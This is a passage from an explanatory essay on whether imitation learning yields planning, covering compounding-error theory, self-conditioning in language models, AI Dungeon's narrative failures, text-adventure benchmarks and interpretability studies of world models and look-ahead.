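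The result is also weaker for experts who don't always respond the same way to the same situation. Most human text comes from such experts, since a person might phrase the same order differently on different days. The shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. The shortfall still doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed cap. But if every step earns reward, in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length, even if the learner can query the expert.

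Foster and colleagues trained one network to imitate another and varied the length of the task. When the task was to make a simulated stick figure walk, the imitator fell short by about the same amount over 500 steps as over 50. In the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator did slightly better on longer tasks, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. The theory seemed to fail when small transformers had to close three kinds of nested brackets in the right order. Given the same number of demonstrations, the imitator did worse on longer strings.

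Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, which meant there was more to learn. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, did rise with length. The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the theorem guarantees for planning. A longer plan often has more parts that depend on one another, as a longer string of brackets does, whereas keeping a stick figure walking for longer mostly means repeating the same movements.

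In one of their examples, two candidate policies are hard to tell apart except in one situation, where the expert's choice would reveal which is right. Neither demonstrations nor DAgger helps, because the expert never enters that situation and the learner has no reason to. An algorithm that deliberately goes there and asks the expert can identify the right policy almost immediately. Similarly, staging the overpass rescue and asking the commander what to do would identify the right harness rule.

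### When the model cannot represent the expert

No network can exactly represent everyone who has written on the internet, so the models that training can choose from don't really include the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that next-token training can then end up with a model about $T$ times as far from the expert as the best available model is, up to the maximum possible distance. Their measure of distance compares the probabilities that two models give to whole texts, and it is zero when the models agree completely.

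Suppose that one fire report in 10,000 is entirely in Latin, and that the candidate models can't use earlier words to tell which language a report is in. The model that produces the best whole reports would almost never write Latin, which is right for 9,999 reports in 10,000. But log loss penalizes that model heavily for every word of the Latin report. The model with the lowest log loss gives Latin a probability of one in 10,000 at every word. A 10,000-word report from that model has a 63% chance of containing some stray Latin, though hardly any real report mixes languages.

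The training data contain enough information to avoid this. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator finds a model whose distance is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, however long the texts are, but the optimisation it requires is impractical for large models. Plain log loss can do even worse than a factor of $T$ if some candidates rule out things that do occur. Rohatgi and colleagues modified it to keep the factor close to $T$, then proved that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those used in methods like DAgger, can do substantially better.

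They also studied a simple class of language models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can get the factor close to a constant for this class. Efficient algorithms can still reduce it somewhat. With a vocabulary of two tokens, one of them can divide the factor by any chosen constant, but this takes more computation.

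These are worst cases, and a factor of $T$ does little harm if the best model is extremely close to the truth. A distance of one in a million grows to at most one in a thousand over 1,000 tokens. So the result is a reason to expect larger models to stay coherent for longer, if they represent the people they imitate more closely.

### When the actions are continuous

Unlike a model choosing a word, which can match a person's choice exactly, a model choosing a steering angle will nearly always be off by a small amount. Comparing whole runs is then useless because the model and the expert disagree almost at once, and the important question is whether small differences grow.

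*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially over a sequence, even under conditions that look safe. In the paper's setting, the expert and the imitator are both smooth and predictable, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge fades if nobody reacts to it. The imitator's errors in use can still be exponentially larger than its errors on the expert's data. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 metres after 100 steps.

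In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't show which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well in the demonstrated situations must destabilise one of the worlds, where its small errors then compound. In a 30-step simulation, doing nothing was worse than imitation at first but better than every learned policy by the end.

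The theorem has exceptions, some of which match existing practice in robotics. Many robots use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a series of actions and carries them all out before observing the results. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that fairly short chunks are enough to stop the exponential growth of errors when the system is stable by itself. Observing less often helps because the growth comes from the policy's reactions to its own errors, and while it isn't reacting, the system's stability makes those errors fade. Predicting a chunk but carrying out only its first action doesn't have this benefit.

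Chunking is not enough if the system is unstable, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no method can keep errors from growing exponentially in such a system if it learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues instead add small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, while recording what the expert meant to do. These demonstrations show the learner how the expert recovers from slight errors. Unlike DAgger, this method requires collecting data only once. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

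A cloned driving policy may learn more about staying on the road from an hour of video in which something keeps nudging the wheel than from many hours of perfect driving. For plans in words, these results matter mainly when someone has to carry out the plan. A language model might get the ladder belt right in its plan, and a cloned robot arm could still fail to fasten it.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

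When a language model fails at a long task, it may have planned badly or it may have made a slip while following a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to plan by putting the plan and all the necessary knowledge in the prompt. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

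All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without reasoning first, it completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above its rate on the first turn. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost without error for as long as the researchers tested them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

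To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues gave models edited conversation histories in which a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the total it started from was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, so long prompts were part of the problem. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

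Larger models handled long sequences better than smaller ones, but they did not handle errors better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it.

This looks like the compounding Ross and Bagnell describe, but the mechanism may be different. The driving policy fails on the verge because it has seen too few examples of verges. A language model has seen plenty of text containing mistakes, and people who make mistakes usually go on making them. If the first fifty answers on a page of sums are full of errors, a good predictor should predict more errors in the next one. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, that training a model to produce the likeliest continuation teaches it to continue its own mistakes. Better imitation wouldn't fix this and could make it worse.

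Reasoning before answering stopped earlier errors from leading to more errors, at least in Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking other models to think step by step was not enough. Telling them to check their earlier work was not enough either, because the checking used up space in the prompt and introduced new mistakes.

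There are two likely reasons for the difference. The Qwen3 models had learned to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly. Their earlier thinking was also removed from the conversation at each turn, and they seemed to work on each new turn without referring back to old answers. Hiding most of the history also helped models that don't think, which suggests the second reason matters. Neither reason strongly supports the view that imitation alone would have solved the problem.

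Thinking also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. GPT-5 with thinking completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and developers have released several stronger generations since.

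Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore allow a model to complete a task ten times as long. The formula only loosely describes the models they tested, whose error rates rose as the task went on.

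Adding up numbers is a narrow task, so the researchers also examined records of failed attempts at more realistic ones, in which AI agents had to search the web, shop online or move objects around a simulated house. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much less certain than the arithmetic results, because deciding what counts as a repeated mistake in such records takes judgement.

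### A few hard steps

If a model's past mistakes mislead it, one solution is to hide its entire history. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* on two puzzles. For every move, they started a new conversation that contained only the winning strategy and the current position. In one puzzle, Checkers Jumping, a block of red pieces and a block of blue pieces swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side.

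This generally worked better than letting the model write out the whole solution, but it created a new problem. If the model made a wrong move, the next conversation started from the resulting position as though the move had been correct. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but the models failed more than half the time on a few, and these difficult moves differed between models. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to lose a red piece when it copied out a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

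Taking a vote among many attempts works well against random errors. If a model is wrong 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, a large enough vote will almost always be right, but if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. With 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when it worked one isolated move at a time, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%.

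Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, accepts a move when several independent attempts agree on it. When they disagree, LEAD has the model write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and tallies which choice for the disputed move each longer attempt implies. Starting earlier can make a hard move much easier. On its hardest move with 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

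LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces from 16% to 56%. GPT-5.2 succeeded 80% of the time with 17 pieces on each side, a puzzle that takes 323 moves. But o4-mini wrote about 7 million tokens per solution for the puzzle with 13 pieces, roughly 15 times as many as with isolated moves and no voting. A model allowed to use tools could have written a short program instead.

Self-conditioning makes mistakes more likely after a history full of mistakes, but it also makes a correct move more likely after a few correct ones. LEAD uses this effect by discarding any longer attempt that disagrees with the moves already made. It doesn't repair a wrong move after making it, so it mostly helps by preventing errors rather than recovering from them.

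The puzzle results are hard to fit to LeCun's curve, because a model can make hundreds of easy moves with almost no errors and then get stuck on a single hard one. Halving the average error rate would help little if the model still couldn't make that move. Errors in a long text stop mattering only if something in the process detects them, and the puzzle results don't support the optimistic view that this happens on its own.

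In both the arithmetic and the puzzle tests, the researchers supplied the plan. Most of the theory is also limited, because it assumes that the learner starts from the same kinds of situation as the expert and covers how closely it will then follow what the expert would do. It therefore applies to unfamiliar situations only when the system's own errors lead it into them. Such errors matter for new plans too, because a model that works out a rescue in writing produces a long text, and an early mistake can spoil the rest, as it can in a long story.

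But the theory explains little about new combinations of familiar things. At the overpass, the imitator has trouble at the first step, before any error has had time to grow. More practice on ordinary rescues wouldn't teach it to order the ladder belt, unless a mistake during practice happened to leave someone hanging in the same way. The theory explains even less about missing concepts, because it assumes the expert's answers are correct. A fire chief from 1890 could answer every question that engineers asked about the burning reactor without mentioning radiation.

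## Why GPT-3 failed at interactive fiction, and how later models do

In interactive fiction, a player types what they want to do in a story and a narrator tells them what happens. In older games, such as *Zork* (1977), the narrator is an ordinary computer program. Narrating such a game is harder for a language model than writing a long story alone, because each reply has to make sense of a command the model didn't choose and also fit everything that has already happened.

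Programmers kept the older games consistent by restricting what players could do. The program stored where every object was and attached conditions to each command. "Go north" worked only if there was an unblocked path north, and the program rejected any command its author hadn't foreseen. A human game master in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons has no fixed list of commands. If a player wants to put out a burning cart with a barrel of soup, the game master has to imagine what the soup would do, much as the fire commander imagined what the harness would do. After a few odd commands, almost every story is a new combination of familiar things, so an imitator that narrated well for hours would probably have learned some form of mental simulation.

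Playing interactive fiction takes different skills from narrating it, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. A player has to find a plan that reaches a goal, while the narrator keeps the world consistent. GPT-3's best-known failures happened while it was narrating, whereas most scores for recent models come from playing.

### AI Dungeon

Nick Walton, an undergraduate at Brigham Young University, wanted a digital game master after playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* recounts that he built one for a hackathon and released it in April 2019 as AI Dungeon. It ran on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each turn the program gave the model only the opening prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures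 created with GPT-2* (2019). The model also wrote the options the player chose from, and one in an early run was "You attack me with a slice of bread".

That December, Walton released a second version that ran on the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. He had trained the model further on stories from a website for interactive gamebooks, and players could now type anything they liked. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020. The stories were much easier to follow, though Game Developer noted that the game sometimes lost track of a situation over several turns.

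In June 2020 Latitude, the company Walton had founded, gave paying subscribers access to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 under the name Dragon. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a Dragon story in which the player, who is looking for a magical book, knocks on a locked door. The music inside stops, footsteps approach, and a voice asks what the player wants the book for. The speaker is the library's guard, who offers to let the player pass if the player wins at chess, promises to fetch the board, and then opens the door. Nobody had written this scene, and its parts fit together well.

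GPT-3 is a good test of what imitation can do, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text, and Latitude's extra training on text adventures was also text prediction. But AI Dungeon was a poor way to examine GPT-3, as Walton warned in August 2020 (nickwalton00, 2020). The game used only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story and blocked certain tokens. If a player wrote their own opening, GPT-2 produced the first reply, to stop people from using the game as a cheap way to access GPT-3. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) reports that players without a subscription got a model called Griffin, which ran on GPT-2 instead of GPT-3. Some of the failures that people blamed on GPT-3 may therefore have come from GPT-2, a much weaker model.

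The published stories are also a biased sample. AI Dungeon let players edit any reply, undo it, or ask for another, so fans could share a story that took many retries, and critics could share the funniest failure. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* estimates that GPT-3 wrote well if someone picked the best of about 20 attempts, and that the other 19 ranged from dull to atrocious. By Wentworth's measure, picking one attempt in 20 takes a little over four bits, so the model could produce good continuations but didn't do so reliably. *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent* reports, from an attempt to learn how sensibly the model would talk about ethics, that its replies also depended heavily on how the story had reached a given point.

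### What the model could not see

A model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. A window of a thousand tokens holds about 750 words, or roughly three pages of a novel. If a story said on its first page that the innkeeper was blind, that page would be outside the window four pages later, and the model might have the innkeeper read a letter. The letter would fit the text the model had, and a person who had read only the last three pages might write the same thing. The system's short window caused the error, and a longer window removes it.

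Latitude tried to work around the limit by letting players pin facts, which the program added to every request. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* reports that this didn't work well, and the pinned facts took up space the story needed in the window.

A better-documented attempt is Spindle, a tool that writes branching stories in which the reader clicks on links to choose what happens next. In *Spinning Coherent Interactive Fiction through Foundation Model Prompts*, Calderwood, Wardrip-Fruin and Mateas trained the largest GPT-3 model on 10,784 passages from such stories. They made three versions, which differed in the information the model received about the story so far before it wrote the next passage. They compared the versions by starting each from the same opening, in which a tornado has destroyed a town and left the reader alone with Robert and Maya. The reader then chooses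 to tell Robert and Maya to stay inside.

The version that was given only the title of the next passage, "tell them to stay inside", wrote about a parent who was driving to collect a daughter from daycare and also had to finish programming a video game. The passage after that was a sword fight against a mop. Another version was also given a list of the characters, places and pronouns mentioned so far. Its passage brought back Robert and Maya, who argued about a trap, but it followed the plot only loosely. The last version was also given a list of events, each reduced to who did what to whom. In its story, the reader ran outside to protect everyone and found a house with no roof and about 20 crying children huddled in the rubble.

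All three versions started from the same model and learned by imitation, so the difference suggests that much of GPT-3's incoherence came from the information it was given. The summaries were also crude, because when the list of events grew too long, the program deleted every other event until it was short enough. But Calderwood and colleagues chose the sample passages themselves and say they can't make objective claims about the improvement, since they didn't measure coherence. Each version was also trained separately and could learn to use the kind of summary it would get. A model without that practice might have benefited less from the lists.

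### What usually happens in stories

The context window can't explain every contradiction. Players of AI Dungeon saw characters change sex in the middle of a scene, and GPT-3 could make the same mistake about something it had just read. In a passage of a few sentences, a friend called Sally was described several times as a man, but GPT-3 still called Sally "she" with a probability close to 100%. In another short passage, Sally had no arms. The narrator went running and passed three friends, who each waved hello, and then passed Sally. GPT-3 gave a probability of 35% to the word "waved" for Sally too, and the program happened to pick it.

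In ordinary text, nearly everyone called Sally is a woman, and when three friends wave, the fourth usually does too. GPT-3 followed these patterns where a player would have noticed the fact that made the story different. The training objective explains why it might learn the common patterns first. Men called Sally are so rare in the training data that learning to handle them barely improves the average loss.

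When an author has said that Sally is a man, the rest of the text nearly always calls him "he", and a model that has learned this has a lower loss than one that hasn't. Calling Sally "she" is therefore a failure of imitation, although the training objective only weakly penalizes it. Drawing words at random makes such mistakes more visible, because a model that gives an impossible event a 35% chance will write it about one time in three.

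The tendency to accept whatever the player asserts has a different cause. *AI Dungeon*, a blog post, describes a game whose player was Paco, an android security guard in a futuristic city. The player typed that Paco turned a guard into a chicken, and the game replied that Paco was now a chicken. When Paco laid an egg, someone insulted him for it. The player then had him sing like a whale, and the game described a whale song. By the end, Paco was in a chicken coop, had turned into a chicken again, and was listening to a guard sing to him. The player concluded that it was "scary how bad GPT-3 is", but did not record which of the game's models had produced the story.

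The transcript contains two separate errors. The game turned the wrong character into a chicken, which is a failure to understand the sentence. It also allowed an android with a laser pistol and no magic to turn anyone into a chicken, which is arguably good imitation. AI Dungeon rewrote each command as part of the story, so "search for another book" became "You search for another book." In a novel, a sentence in which the hero turns a guard into a chicken is rarely followed by one saying that he can't. The model had learned from stories, whose authors decide what happens, so it accepted every command as a co-author's addition to the story.

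In transcripts of *Zork*, the program often refuses commands, so log loss would reward a model trained on them for refusing commands too. This fault therefore lay in the choice of demonstrations and the way the game presented commands, not in imitation as such. So an imitator can't be relied on to object to a bad plan. If someone tells it that the harness worked perfectly, the most likely continuation may describe the woman as safely on the ground and grateful.

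### Keeping track of the bullets

*COTTAGE* (Dong, 2023), a master's thesis on text adventures, describes an AI Dungeon player who fires every bullet in a gun and then tries to shoot a bodyguard with it. The game should have refused the last shot but described it as if the gun were still loaded. Dong attributes the failure to GPT-2 in one place and GPT-3 in another, so it isn't clear how capable the model was.

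The rewritten command is part of the explanation, since "You shoot the bodyguard" already describes a shot being fired. But a human narrator who remembered that the gun was empty could still have written that it clicked. A conventional game would store the number of bullets and subtract one for each shot, but AI Dungeon stored only text. The model therefore had to find every earlier shot and work out how many bullets remained, and it had to do this again for each new token, in a single pass through its layers.

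Dong's remedy gives the model a record to work with. In CORRPUS, a system that Dong and colleagues first built for understanding stories, a program represents the people and objects in a story, along with their properties. After each sentence, Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, writes a line or two of code that updates the record:

$$W_{i+1} = U_i(W_i)$$

where $W_i$ is the state of the world before sentence $i$ and $U_i$ is the update that the model writes for that sentence. If the record says the gun holds one bullet and the sentence says that the player fires, the update leaves none.

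COTTAGE, the full game, also gives each action a list of preconditions and effects. In Dong's example, a bush has a single rose, which a player can pick only if it isn't already in their inventory. Picking it puts it there. Shooting would require at least one bullet. If a command's preconditions aren't all met, the program rejects it, and the language model only has to describe the refusal. Dong reports that human judges found the games more consistent and more flexible with this system.

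The remedy works only if the language model can write suitable preconditions, so models of this period did have access to the fact that an empty gun can't fire, but they didn't reliably use it when continuing a story. This is a weakness of the models, but the stories they learned from may have contributed to it. An author might count the bullets in a notebook or in their head without including the count in the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, hoped to fill this gap with dungeon stories annotated with the narrator's thoughts.

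CORRPUS is weaker evidence that imitation can produce a consistent world, because an ordinary program keeps track of the world's state, which was the hardest part for GPT-3. The program stores every number reliably and rejects an impossible shot every time. The language model still does an important part of the narrating, because it has to recognise which facts matter and translate them into code.

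### The man who would not leave

Most people who published a story from AI Dungeon had edited it first. *Experimenting with AI Dungeon* tested the game without such editing. The player's character was a dog with human abilities, standing in Glasgow Central Station, and its train to Manchester had just been cancelled.

While the dog was talking to a woman at the customer service desk, the game had it walk "towards the next carriage", as if it were already on a train. The game then treated this error as a fact, and a few turns later a man approached from the other end of the carriage. It later sent the dog to catch a train from Parkhead, a part of Glasgow that has had no station of that name since the 1960s. Soon the dog was standing at Parkhead station, and the game still had not mentioned that the traveller was a dog.

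The dog eventually got on a train, where the writer referred to another passenger as "the Gamer". After that, the game kept bringing him back. He recommended a subscription to an online game and promised a discount code, which he didn't hand over until much later. When the dog got off at Manchester, he was on the platform, although he had stayed in his seat. He followed the dog into a public bathroom and then onto a bus. The writer tried ignoring him, locking a door, texting the police and howling, but reply after reply began with "The Gamer says".

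This looks like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total tests. It is the cause of AI Dungeon's failures most closely related to imitation itself, because a good predictor should predict that a man who appears in every paragraph will appear in the next.

A player could fix the problem by deleting the first reply that went wrong, because the model would then continue from a text without the error. Mitchell observes that AI Dungeon's controls made this so easy that players acted more like co-authors than readers. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* proposes saving every branch of every story so that players could pick the continuations that made sense. The players would then serve as the model's long-term memory. Both remedies can fix the fault, but they depend on a person to notice the error.

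### Later models as players

Language models have since become far better narrators in casual use, but the reasons are hard to separate. Compared with GPT-3, the models in the tests below have longer context windows, better training data and a great deal of post-training, which for the leading ones includes reinforcement learning. How well or badly such a model plays therefore doesn't by itself show whether imitation can produce sensible plans.

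The largest test of models as players uses 25 games that Infocom, the publisher of *Zork*, released in the 1980s. A game could take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of exact commands. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave each model up to 500 turns per game. At every turn, the model saw the full history of the game, wrote brief reasoning, and entered one command. It could also return to any earlier point, as people do with saved games. *TextQuests* measured how many of the steps needed to finish the game each model completed, because the games' own scores also reward exploration.

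They ran each game twice, once without help and once with the official hint booklet in the prompt. The booklets give a series of hints for each puzzle, not a full solution. Some hints are quite cryptic, and the player still has to apply them at the right time.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
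| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints. Extra turns made little difference, since GPT-5's progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2% when it had 800 turns. Hints helped the strongest models far more, which suggests that they could often carry out a solution they couldn't find. People got stuck on these puzzles too, which is why Infocom published hint booklets. The games are also old and famous, so the models may have read solutions to some of them in training, and their scores may overstate how well they handle a new game.

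The prompts could run to more than 100,000 tokens, a hundred times what AI Dungeon gave GPT-3, and no earlier part of the game was cut. The models still made mistakes about the past. In *Zork I* they wrote that they had dropped a matchbook in the studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer* most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just used. As the history grew longer, the models tended to repeat old actions when they needed a new plan. The short context window was therefore only one reason for the forgetting in AI Dungeon. With a longer window, a model still has the harder job of finding the right fact in it.

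*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested newer models only on *Zork I*, and they did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points. A detailed manual didn't raise the scores, and neither did letting the models think longer before each move.

The transcripts include some failures that mental simulation should prevent. In one game, Claude was carrying too much to climb a chimney that led back to the house, where players score points by putting treasures in a trophy case. It dropped a painting and a bag to fit, and arrived at the trophy case with nothing to put in it. Then it climbed down through a trap door to fetch what it had dropped, although it had used that door before and should have known that it slams shut behind the player. In another game, it left its lantern in a maze to mark the way and later walked into a dark area without a light. Briefly imagining each plan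 before acting, as the commander did with each rescue, would have caught both mistakes.

Gerrits suspects that such failures reflect a difference in kind between these models and people, and that larger models may not overcome it. The experiment is too small to support that, with only five games per setting and no human players for comparison. A game also ended whenever the character died, whereas the models in *TextQuests* could go back and try again. Phan and colleagues found that this option added more than 10 percentage points to some models' progress. Developers have released several stronger models since the test.

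*Zork* rewards players who learn from their failures, and so does the card game Earthborne Rangers. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI used it to test Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The game isn't interactive fiction, but the test measured improvement over many games more directly. The models had the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and the researchers encouraged them to take notes. They stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21 and showed no improvement over 30 games. This fits Byrnes's doubts about whether notes can replace lasting learning. But these models had been through reinforcement learning, so the result is only weak evidence about whether imitators are any worse at learning from failure.

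### Later models as narrators

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests models on something close to the narrator's job. The model receives a world built by someone else, with its places, people and objects stored in a program. As a story arrives in instalments, the model has to use software tools to read the stored state and edit it to match. Like CORRPUS, the program keeps a reliable record, but unlike COTTAGE, it doesn't check whether an event makes sense, so the model could make an empty gun fire.

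The test also checks how the world reached its final state. In one of the researchers' examples, a courier carries a card to the east gate, and a guard uses the card to open it. If the gate ends up open but the courier never handed over the card, the final state looks right even though a required event never happened. Chen and colleagues therefore give one score for carrying out the events and another for getting the relations between them right, such as which event caused which and which had to come first.

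Of the eight models tested, Qwen-3.8-Max did best, completing 81% of the required items and getting 74% of the relations right. The others completed 69% to 75% of the items but got 51% to 63% of the relations right. The models did worse when they had to build more of the world themselves. At the easiest level, the program came with all the types of object and everything they could do, and the models got 68% of the causal relations right on average. At the hardest level, they started with only a map, and the average fell to 36%. Scores also fell from one instalment to the next at every level.

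These models had the reliable record that AI Dungeon lacked, and they still confused causes and effects. So the missing record can't have been GPT-3's only problem as a narrator. It's less clear how far the result applies to the best current models, because many of the eight were small, inexpensive versions. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since the full GLM 5.3 did worse than its smaller Flash version. Another language model judged whether events had happened, and it may have made mistakes. The researchers also tested five of the eight models on only nine cases, which they had picked because those cases separated the first three models well.

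In a second part of the test, models had to predict what would happen next in a world with fixed rules. Scores ranged from 0, for getting no changes right, to 1, for predicting every change exactly and adding no false ones. When the models had the rules but got no feedback, their average score fell from 0.68 in the first period to 0.44 in the last. When they had only a rough description of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. They were much better at predicting which rules would take effect than at working out the resulting numbers.

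Feedback nearly stopped the decline in another version of the task, where a model controlled one character and was told after each step what had actually happened. With the same rough description of the rules, its average score stayed close to 0.4 throughout. But when the models had to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead in one go, none scored above 0.23.

A rescue like the one at the overpass is closer to the conditions in which the models did best. The commander knew how straps and bodies behave and had to plan only a minute or so ahead. The test gives much less reason to expect good plans when they depend on a long chain of events, the rules are only partly known, and nobody can report back until the plan is under way.

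## Whether imitators learn to simulate and plan

A system that orders the ladder belt at the overpass may have predicted that the harness would bend the woman's back. Or it may have relied on some cue that usually goes with belts, in which case it could easily get the next rescue wrong. Researchers can't tell which happened from a game score, but they can sometimes find out by looking inside the network. Training on experts' actions might be enough to make a network simulate. If it isn't, engineers can add the experts' thoughts to the demonstrations, or connect the imitator to a separate world model that predicts the results of possible actions.

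### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a world model in a version of GPT small enough to study closely. They trained it on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The transcripts represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no description of the board, which squares are neighbours, or what makes a move legal.

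After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

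To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that predict a fact from a network's activations. The best probe was wrong about the state of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. So they edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. The network's predicted moves changed to match, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for unprecedented boards that no legal game could produce.

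Li and colleagues needed fairly complicated probes because they tried to read each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Simple probes can read the board in that form.

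This is good evidence that training on next-move prediction alone can produce something like Craik's small-scale model. But the network only tracks the current state of the board. A planner also has to work out what would follow from a move, which the network didn't need to learn in order to predict moves in random games.

### Looking ahead

Chess is a better place to look for planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. They removed the search program, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. To find positions where foresight probably mattered, they kept only puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

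They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which a different move was best, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than other squares, excluding those with an obvious reason to matter, such as the one where the winning move lands. At one layer, replacing its activations reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing those of the most sensitive remaining square would typically have lowered it to about 37%.

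Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the square of the move the network is about to make. It often uses a single number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero would cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. A simple probe could predict the player's following move with 92% accuracy.

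Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the chess network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. The network may not act on what it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned habits override its look-ahead.

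Leela is an unusual imitator. As in AlphaZero, the network learns to predict the moves that the search program selects. The expert it imitates is therefore a planner, and the network learned to do some of the planning itself, which supports the optimistic view. But the search program uses the network to judge positions, so the two improve together, and the results of games correct them both. The engine can also generate as many positions as it needs in which looking ahead changes the choice of move, whereas few fire commanders have left records of more than a handful of such cases.

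In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar finding about language. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and the line it then wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted one for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

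Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so it isn't a pure imitator, but prediction alone would also reward planning ahead for a rhyme. Poets choose the middle of a line to suit its end, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will be better at predicting the words that lead up to it. However, a couplet requires only a short plan, and the training text contains a great many couplets.

### A map of Manhattan

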